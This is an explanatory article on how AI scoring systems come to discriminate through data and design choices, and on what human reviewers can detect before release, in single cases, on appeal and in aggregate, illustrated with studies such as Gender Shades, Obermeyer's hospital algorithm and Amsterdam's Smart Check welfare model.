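# Human review as a safeguard against discrimination by AI systems

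## How data and design choices produce discrimination, and where people can check

Human review is any check on an AI system's data, design, recommendations or decisions by a person with the power to change them. Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use AI systems to score or rank people, and some of these systems have treated women, ethnic minorities or poorer people worse than others. Many laws and company policies therefore put a person somewhere in the process, on the assumption that this person can catch discriminatory results caused by the system's data or its engineers.

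Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that they assume people can catch mistaken or biased predictions. Green considers this assumption unfounded, since most of the research in the survey suggests that people cannot do so reliably, and argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, a report from the US think tank Brookings, treats fairness as a human judgement that no formula can settle, and concludes that automated decisions with serious consequences need human involvement. The two positions are compatible, since human review may be necessary and still fail. Whether it works depends largely on how the discrimination arises and whether anyone in the process can see it.

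Most systems that score people are built with supervised learning, in which a program derives a formula from past cases. Engineers gather training data, which for a lender might include inputs such as each past borrower's income and occupation, and a label recording whether the person repaid. The program compares the formula's predictions with the labels and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the formula to reduce the average error. Engineers set some cases aside as test data to measure how well the finished formula predicts their labels. The formula then gives each new applicant a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no. The system's recommendation is the score, ranking or yes/no advice shown to the person who checks the case.

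### Too few examples of one group

Training data are non-representative when some groups are too few in them, or too unlike the people the system will judge. The harm comes from the word "average" in the description above. With two groups, A and B, the program minimises

average error = (A's share × A's error) + (B's share × B's error).

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for students who are learning English, uses this sum to show that each group influences the formula in proportion to its share of the data. If group A makes up 95% of the cases and group B the rest, an adjustment that cuts A's error by one point lowers the average even when it raises B's error by eighteen. This can happen even when the sample mirrors the population exactly. *Fairness*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, gives the example of Sikhs, who make up less than 0.2% of the US population, so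 a random sample contains very few of them.

In an invented example, an employer's system scores job applicants partly on their reference letters. The system learned mostly from group A's data, and group B's referees praise people in a different style, so equally good applicants from B score lower. Among qualified applicants, scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 70 in A and 62 in B, and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The employer accepts everyone who scores 60 or more. That cut-off is one standard deviation below the mean for A but only a fifth of a standard deviation below the mean for B, so 84% of qualified applicants from A pass, compared with 58% from B.

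Suppose that A makes up 95% of the test data. The overall acceptance rate for qualified applicants is then 0.95 × 84% plus 0.05 × 58%, or 83%. An engineer who looks only at that figure would miss B's much lower rate, because removing B from the test would raise the overall rate by only about one point. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe a similar problem with commercial face-analysis software. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test sets, so products that failed on those images still had good overall results.

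It is less clear how often a shortage of examples does real harm in this way. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using seven public datasets on subjects such as income, credit, reoffending and chest X-rays. They deleted growing shares of the disadvantaged group from the training data and left the test data whole. They then compared how often the system recognised true positive cases in each group, the same kind of figure as the 84% and 58% above. On most datasets the gap hardly changed, even when the training data included nobody from the disadvantaged group. The clearest exceptions concerned sex. With no women in the training data, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21 for predicting high incomes and from 0.01 to 0.06 for reading chest X-rays.

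Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They further trained existing models on datasets of equal size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the data included them. On skin images, accuracy for images from one source was almost 10% lower when the data included none from that source. They argue that a group's share matters when the model already represents the groups as distinct, because otherwise what it learns from one group carries over to the other.

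Neither team tested a system in live use, and Ceccon and colleagues warn that their result does not justify neglecting inclusion. They advise using scarce data about a small group for testing rather than training. Including equal numbers from each group does not guarantee equal accuracy. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows mathematically that when two groups share one formula, the same inaccuracy in it can cause larger errors for one group than the other, because their inputs follow different distributions.

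### Prejudice in the records

Historical prejudice and under-representation are different faults, though they can look the same in a system's results. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hypothetical bank whose system gives women lower credit scores. The bank may hold too few records of female borrowers for the formula to fit them, or its staff may have turned women down out of prejudice in the past, and the formula reproduces that pattern. Collecting more records of women may fix a shortage, but it won't correct for prejudice if the new records contain it too.

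Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers. One engineer's smile detector misses too many women's smiles, so she adds pictures of women to the data and the problem shrinks. Her colleague's system rarely rates female job candidates as suitable. He adds many more women to the data but sees no change, because the labels are ratings from people who underrated women.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its own earlier admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors had done. Amazon dropped a recruiting tool that had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and that marked down any résumé containing the word "women's". *Data Governance for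 Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the Amazon case as one in which the data accurately recorded an unjust world. Someone checking those records for mistakes could have found none.

In experiments, false labels do far more damage than leaving people out of the training data. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative. On the chest X-rays, changing a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.09, more than removing every woman had. Changing all of them widened it to 0.48. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the average gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons when the group was left out of training entirely than when it was kept in, although most of those differences were within the margin of error.

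The damage from mislabelled data depends on whether the program can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers mislabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly only where a model could very reliably identify the group from the image.

A reviewer can count how many women a dataset contains. Labels that reflect past prejudice are harder to notice, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Ceccon and colleagues point out that a system that copies the prejudice then scores well on the test.

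### Choices that engineers make

An AI system can discriminate even when its data is balanced and its records are accurate. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that entirely innocent choices about features and how to weigh errors can harm one group more than others.

The target variable is the measurable outcome that engineers choose for the system to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and train delays will make them late more often. The system will rate them lower even if they do better than their colleagues in every other respect. Arrests, a common stand-in for crime, have the same weakness. Suresh and Guttag explain that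 police patrol minority districts more heavily, so arrests there depend on the amount of policing as well as on people's conduct.

Proxies are permitted inputs, such as a postcode, that carry information about a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as sex, race or age on which the law forbids discrimination. This information can remain in the data after the characteristic is deleted. The ICO gives the example of a system that uses working hours in a redundancy exercise, in a sector where more women than men work part-time. Ceccon and colleagues found that a model could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly.

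Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) describe how the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, objected that the lender Upstart's model used the name of an applicant's college. Investigators confirmed a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They then tried different combinations of inputs and found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its own model. The account is reprinted in Black and Stoyanovich's course reader, *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*.

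Ignoring a characteristic can also cause a disparity. Brookings cites research by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel on risk scores for defendants. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and judges may be less likely to release a woman than an equally dangerous man.

Engineers must also decide how to handle missing data in people's files. Suppose a lender has records on 900 established residents and 100 recent immigrants, and the length of credit history is blank for 5% of the residents and 40% of the immigrants. If engineers drop the incomplete files, the immigrants' share of the training data falls from 10% to under 7%. If they fill the blanks with zero, someone who repaid loans abroad for twenty years looks like someone who never borrowed. If they fill them with the average, every immigrant with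 a blank gets the same credit history length, regardless of their actual history. Black and Stoyanovich place this choice under data preprocessing and list research on how such fill-in rules affect fairness in clinical data.

The objective is the quantity that the program minimises in training. It is usually average error, but engineers can give extra weight to a small group's errors or minimise the error of whichever group fares worst. They also decide whether to use one model for everyone. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. Suresh and Guttag conclude that a single model for predicting diabetes complications may suit none of these groups well, even if the training data represents them all equally.

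The last design choice is the cut-off. In the job example, raising it from 60 to 70 reduces acceptance among qualified applicants from 84% to 50% in group A, and from 58% to 21% in group B. Qualified applicants from B go from being about two-thirds as likely to pass as those from A to less than half as likely. Lowering the cut-off to 50 raises the rates to 98% and 88%, but also accepts more unqualified people from both groups. A separate cut-off of 52 for B would equalise the rates at 84%, but it would treat applicants differently because of their group. Upstart's investigators dismissed techniques that use protected characteristics to change a model's behaviour, apparently out of legal caution.

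### When a disparity counts as discrimination

A disparity is a difference between groups in selection rates or error rates. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system accepts. Dividing one group's rate by another's gives the selection-rate ratio, and a ratio of 1 means parity. An error rate measures how often the system makes a mistake, such as the share of qualified people it rejects. Everyone in the job example is qualified, so every rejection is a mistake, and the gap between the 16% of A and the 42% of B whom the system rejects is an error-rate disparity.

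Equal error rates and equal selection rates can conflict when groups differ in the outcome the system predicts. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified and 40 of 100 from another. A system that makes no mistakes accepts exactly those people, so it has no error-rate disparity, but its selection-rate ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. To reach a ratio of 1 by accepting 50 from each group, it must reject at least ten qualified people from the first group and accept at least ten unqualified people from the second.

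Error rates can also conflict with each other. COMPAS is a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, who were more likely than comparable white defendants to receive a high score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that Black and white defendants with the same high score reoffended at almost equal rates.

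An invented example shows how a program can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Of 100 defendants in the first group, 50 will reoffend, and the program flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly. Of 100 in the second group, 20 will reoffend, and it flags 20, 12 of them correctly. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups. But among the people who will not reoffend, the program wrongly flags 20 of 50 in the first group (40%) and 8 of 80 in the second (10%). A reviewer who wants to remove disparity therefore has to decide which kind matters most in the case at hand.

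A disparity alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. The ICO notes that the bank's lower scores for women may be lawful in the UK if using the system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Black, Naidu and colleagues explain that in the United States, a company may have to replace a model when another performs equally well with less effect on a protected group. The law can also allow treatment that people consider unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a system may sort people into new classes that match no protected characteristic, and most non-discrimination statutes do not cover those classes.

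### Four points of review

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that oversight can happen at different stages of a system's life. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which tracks many decisions over time and can lead to retraining or redesign. They class monitoring of fairness between groups as systemic oversight. People can also check a system before its release and review decisions on appeal.

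| Point of review | What the person examines | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data and design, before use | Training data, labels, target variable, inputs, cut-off, test results by group | Any of these, or the plan to use the system at all |
| Each case, before a decision | One recommendation and one person's file | That decision, by an override |
| Appeals, after a decision | A case in which the person affected has objected | That decision, by reversing it |
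| Totals, during use | Selection rates and error rates by group | The system or the procedure, through its engineers and managers |

In policies, "oversight" usually means human review of individual cases. Green defines it as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) provides for a person who can disregard, override or reverse an output. In its audit toolkit, *Discrimination and bias*, the ICO also asks organisations to have suitable experts check outputs for fairness before a system goes live.

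The job example shows that people can see different things at each of the four points. Before release, anyone who splits the test results by group can see the gap between 84% and 58%, provided the test is large enough. A test with 1,000 qualified people includes 50 from group B, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce so wide a gap, but a test with 200 includes only ten from B, so chance could produce it.

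A reviewer who handles one applicant from B with a score of 57 cannot tell from the file that equally good applicants from A score eight points higher on average. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes the reviewer even less likely to challenge the score.

Appeals can also mislead officials about which group the system disadvantages. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, the system wrongly rejects about 151 from A and 21 from B. If all of them appealed and won, 88% of the successful appeals would come from A, the group the system favours, and an official who read only the appeal files might conclude that A was being treated unfairly. Many people never get to appeal. Green notes that people affected by automated decisions often receive no notice of them and no real chance to challenge them.

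If an organisation records which group each applicant belongs to, it can check its overall results for gaps in selection rates between groups. False rejections are harder to count, because an employer seldom learns how well the people it turned away would have done the job.

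## Reviewing the training data and the design before a system is used

A full review of a system's data and design, before the system goes live, has six steps.

1. Compare the data with the people the system will judge. Reviewers set each group's share of the training and test data beside its share of future applicants. They do the same for combinations, because a dataset with plenty of women and plenty of older people can still contain few older women. They also check whether the outcome is as common in the data as in real life.
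2. Question the target variable. Reviewers look for a second measure of whatever the target stands for. If a system predicts supervisors' ratings of sales staff, they can check whether men and women with equal sales get equal ratings.
3. Look for proxies. Engineers train a second program to guess each person's protected characteristic from the permitted inputs. If it guesses much better than chance, the inputs contain proxies.
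4. Test error rates by subgroup. This requires records of people's protected characteristics and enough test cases from every subgroup.
5. Vary the design. Engineers retrain the system with other targets, inputs, weights and cut-offs, and compare the accuracy and disparities of each version.
6. Run a pilot on new cases. Staff should also investigate a random sample of the people whom the system did not flag, because otherwise nobody learns whom it missed.

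### Testing each subgroup

The best-known subgroup test, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set.

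Darker-skinned women accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors, although the products were right 88% to 94% of the time overall. Buolamwini and Gebru note that a company might use such an overall figure to argue that its product was ready for sale. Splitting the results only by sex or only by skin type would also have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people.

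Poor photographs could have explained the gap, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed South Africa separately, because its photos were consistent in quality and its members of parliament varied widely in skin type. The pattern was much the same there, and Microsoft's product made errors only on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish the cause, because the companies did not describe their training data. An outside test can find a disparity, but tracing its cause requires engineers with access to the system.

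The three companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the public did, and all released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
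| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

The companies' overall error rates also fell, by 6 to 8 percentage points, so they did not have to sacrifice accuracy to make error rates more equal. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the first test prompted the improvement, but does not prove it, because nobody had measured those two companies' earlier versions. The other three may also have tuned their products to photographs like these.

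A reported error rate also depends on which answers the company counts. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, compared with the 17.0% in the table. IBM had counted only the answers that its product gave with more than 99% confidence.

Police and border agencies want software that recognises who someone is, which is a different task from guessing the person's sex. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, covering most of the industry. One task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, and the rate was often highest for African American women. Those algorithms are now seven years old, so an agency buying software today needs test results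 by group for the version it will use, even if its staff will check the matches.

### A target that hides the disparity

A subgroup test compares predictions with labels, so it cannot reveal that the labels measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a commercial system that US hospitals used to choose patients with complex illnesses for a programme of dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

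The system did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year as a proxy for health need. Using costs this way was standard in the industry, and sicker patients do have higher costs on average.

The researchers had the system's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, along with their later costs and medical records. They first compared the scores with the patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with equal scores.

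They then compared the scores with patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. The scores understated Black patients' needs because hospitals and insurers spent less on them, by an average of $1,801 a year compared with white patients who had the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor patients' difficulty in reaching care, low trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, a system that predicts costs accurately will underrate the needs of people on whom less is spent.

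To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also varied the design by training three new models on the same inputs, each with a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

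| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. It also identified more of the illness the programme was meant to treat, but missed some of the most expensive patients.

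The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and costs, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This figure comes from recalculating scores on existing records, so it does not show how many more Black patients hospitals would enrol.

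The study also shows that the doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made their share 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. If the difference was real, the doctors achieved about a tenth of the increase that a model with a better target could have achieved among patients with the same scores.

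### Whether engineers act on a warning

A review achieves little unless engineers notice a problem and know how to fix it. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on this with about 400 engineers. Most were students in a university machine-learning course who did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from the kind of personal details found in a job application. The researchers compared the predictions with the real scores of 20,000 people. They also tested the programs on pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

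The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received realistic but flawed data, in which the sample did not represent the population. The second received data without that flaw. The third received the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder, and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample, for instance by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents.

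Flawed training data caused most of the bias in the study, and better data reduced it. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to rewards for accuracy when they had good data.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. A program that underrates every woman by ten points is biased against women. If it instead underrates half of them by ten points and overrates the other half by ten, it is equally inaccurate but has no bias against women as a group.

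Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. An organisation that circulates guidance on bias therefore needs to check whether its engineers have applied it correctly.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on an implicit bias test wrote less biased programs. However, two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. This suggests that a mixed team helps because its members make different mistakes.

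The researchers warn that their results may be specific to this setting. Most participants were also early in their careers, and predicting maths scores for a course has no consequences for the people scored. Even so, the engineers who received flawed data without a reminder were in much the same position as many engineers at work, and their programs generally reproduced the flaw.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

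Some organisations do not test for bias at all. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam did far more but still eventually abandoned its system.

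When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators and find more errors among those it sent.

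The training data were 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the people in them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. This mismatch affects what a score means. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If that score meant a 56% chance of meriting investigation among people like those in the training data, half of whom merited it, the odds were 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of real applicants merit investigation, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 7/93, which gives 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. The 7% is a rough guide, since caseworkers make mistakes, but the cut-off was probably much too low for real applicants.

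The city also tried to keep proxies out. The final model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and postcode. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end, partly because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

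It then ran the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model did not use nationality as an input, but it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports calculated several disparities between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this first model.

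| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off by the first three measures, and Dutch applicants were worse off by the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations harm people and that every group should bear an equal share of that burden. Unusually, it also tested its caseworkers, who showed the opposite pattern and more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women.

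To correct the model, engineers reweighted the training data. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western people in the data have the label "investigation worthy", as do 40 of 100 Western people. Engineers count each of those 60 people as 0.83 and each of those 40 as 1.25. Among people without the label, they count each non-Western person as 1.25 and each Western person as 0.83. Both groups then have a weighted total of 50 with the label and 50 without, so the program no longer learns a link between nationality and the label.

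The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in testing. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The disparity between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

In 2023 the city piloted the model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more at risk than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased while the chance of finding a problem hardly changed. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse found no clear explanation for why the groups more at risk of being wrongly flagged had reversed. Lighthouse relied on totals that the city had calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

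The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the project was useful enough to justify that risk. The responsible alderman stopped it in November 2023 because the city had made preventing unintended discrimination a condition and could not be certain of meeting it. The council agreed the following April.

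Smart Check also included human review of individual cases. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public list of government algorithms, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision. The city planned to use training and written instructions to counter automation bias. These employees might have spotted mistakes in individual files, but the disparity between women and men became visible only when the city added up the results.

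### Faults that appear only in use

Review before release works best on faults that reviewers can detect from past records. Groups missing from the data and unequal error rates are the easiest to find. A poorly chosen prediction target takes more work to find, because reviewers need a second measure to compare it with, such as the hospital's blood tests. Amsterdam had no independent check on its labels. City investigators produced the labels in the training data and also decided which of the model's flags were wrong, so the test could not have exposed a prejudice the investigators shared.

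Hilde Weerts, a researcher on fairness in machine learning, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. That seems too strong a claim about disparities in scores. Obermeyer and colleagues worked entirely from past patients' records, and a manufacturer with similar records could have made the same comparison before selling its system.

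Weerts's point is more convincing where the outcome depends on what people do with a system. Old records cannot show how doctors will respond to a new score, or whether next year's applicants will resemble last year's. A pilot can provide some evidence, but only if it is large enough. Suppose a model wrongly flags 13.7% of men, the rate for Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's first test, and 16.7% of women, a rate 22% higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a city needs about 2,200 applicants of each sex. Reaching that number for a small minority could take years, so a city may have to launch a system before it can tell whether that minority is worse off, and keep measuring afterwards.

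## What a reviewer can and cannot see in a single case

Once a system is in use, reviewers usually check its recommendations one file at a time. Discrimination is often a pattern across many people, so a single file may contain no sign of it. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that a prejudiced person's attitudes can alert the victim to discrimination, but an automated system gives no such signal. They conclude that intuition, which discrimination cases have mostly relied on, no longer works for detecting discrimination.

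A reviewer may notice the first three faults in this table while handling one case. The other three require information about other people.

| Fault | Example | What a reviewer needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | A loan that the applicant repaid appears as unpaid | A document to compare with the file |
| Missing context | A gap in employment was due to illness | A conversation with the applicant |
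| Irrelevant reason | A résumé loses points for the word "women's" | An explanation of the score |
| Cut-off too strict for one group | 84% of qualified applicants from A pass, but only 58% from B | Results for many people in both groups |
| Poor target variable | A hospital's system predicts costs instead of illness | A second measure of the outcome, for many patients |
| Earlier screening | A filter removes most women before the review starts | Records of people who never reached the reviewer |

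Earlier screening can make a biased process look fair to the reviewer. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and an automatic filter passes 120 of the men and 60 of the women. The reviewer then approves half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women for an interview. The reviewer sees equal approval rates, but 30% of the men who applied get an interview and only 15% of the women.

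### Seeing cases together

People notice discrimination more easily when they see many cases side by side. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes several studies in which students examined a hypothetical company that discriminated by sex in all ten departments. Half the students received everyone's sex, performance and salary in one table, and half received the same data one department at a time. Those who received the single table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

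*Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* used a similar company. Participants easily noticed when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They had more difficulty when the better-qualified sex was underpaid but did not earn less than the other, for example when better-qualified women earned slightly more than the men but much less than their qualifications warranted. Both experiments concerned pay decisions, and even the students who saw one department at a time had more to compare than a reviewer with one file.

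A reviewer who remembers many cases can still misjudge whether a system discriminates if those cases all had the same outcome. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judge the same decisions differently depending on whether they see the accepted or the rejected candidates. People expect equal numbers from each group among the candidates they see, and overlook what they could infer about the others.

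If an employer accepts 40 of 120 men and 10 of 30 women, it accepts a third of each group. A reviewer who reads only the accepted files or only the rejected files can't see that the rates are equal. The accepted files come from 40 men and 10 women, so the reviewer may suspect bias against women, while the rejected files come from 80 men and 20 women and may raise the opposite suspicion. Amsterdam's plan for Smart Check had the same limitation, because employees checked only the applicants the model flagged.

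Reviewers also cannot count on the people affected to point out the pattern. Brake's *Perceiving Subtle Sexism* discusses "attributional ambiguity", a person's uncertainty about whether a bad outcome reflects their own merits or someone else's prejudice. She concludes from the research that women overlook gender bias more often than they wrongly perceive it.

### How many cases a comparison needs

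Suppose a system recommends 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another. To decide how many cases are enough to tell such a gap from luck, statisticians commonly set two requirements. If the true rates are equal, the comparison should wrongly report a gap only 5% of the time, which is the significance level. If the true rates differ by the stated amount, it should detect the gap 80% of the time, which is its power. The number of people needed from each group is

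n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and p̄ is their average. The square roots measure how much the gap varies by chance, first if the rates are equal and then if they differ. The multipliers come from the bell curve: 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and 80% fall below a point 0.842 standard deviations above it.

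For rates of 50% and 35%, the two terms in the bracket are 1.37 and 0.58, which add up to 1.95. Dividing by the gap of 0.15 gives 13, and squaring that gives about 170 people per group. Rates of 50% and 45% require about 1,565 people per group, because a gap one-third the size needs roughly nine times as many cases.

A reviewer who handles 20 files a week, half from each group, would need 17 weeks to see enough cases to detect the larger gap and three years to detect the smaller one. Engineers may well have changed the system by then. If the disadvantaged group makes up only 5% of applicants, about 90 of its members are enough to detect the larger gap, because the reviewer can compare them with many more people from the other group. But the reviewer would need 90 weeks to see those 90 people among 1,800 files. In either case, the reviewer also has to keep a tally, since nobody can estimate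 such rates reliably from memory.

According to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), disparities across a population can expose discrimination even when individual instances are hard to detect. But a disparity of 15 percentage points does not show which rejected applicants the system treated unfairly, so a reviewer does not know whose decision to change.

### Testing one file by altering it

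Software can help a reviewer judge a single case by comparing the real person with hypothetical ones. In *Taming the AI Monster*, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024) imagine a university employee, Unica, who oversees a system that scores PhD applicants on the ranking of their last university, their grades and a test result. Unica rejects applicants who score below a cut-off unless she suspects the score is unfair, in which case she decides for herself.

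The proposed software invents applicants who closely resemble the real one and runs them through the scoring system. It alerts Unica if, for any invented applicant,

difference in scores > f(difference in inputs)

where f is a rule, set in advance, for how far apart the scores of similar people may be. For example, an applicant with a test result of 80 might score 49, just below a cut-off of 50, while an invented applicant with a test result of 81 and otherwise identical inputs scores 62. Comparing only real applicants could miss this, because nobody with that exact combination may have applied. Unica still has to judge the alert, since there may be a good reason to treat two similar people differently.

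This method detects only unfairness that the scoring system itself introduces. Baum and colleagues explicitly exclude unfairness in society, in the input data, and in how people interpret and use the score. A hospital system that predicts costs could pass the test by giving similar scores to patients with similar records, and still underrate the needs of Black patients.

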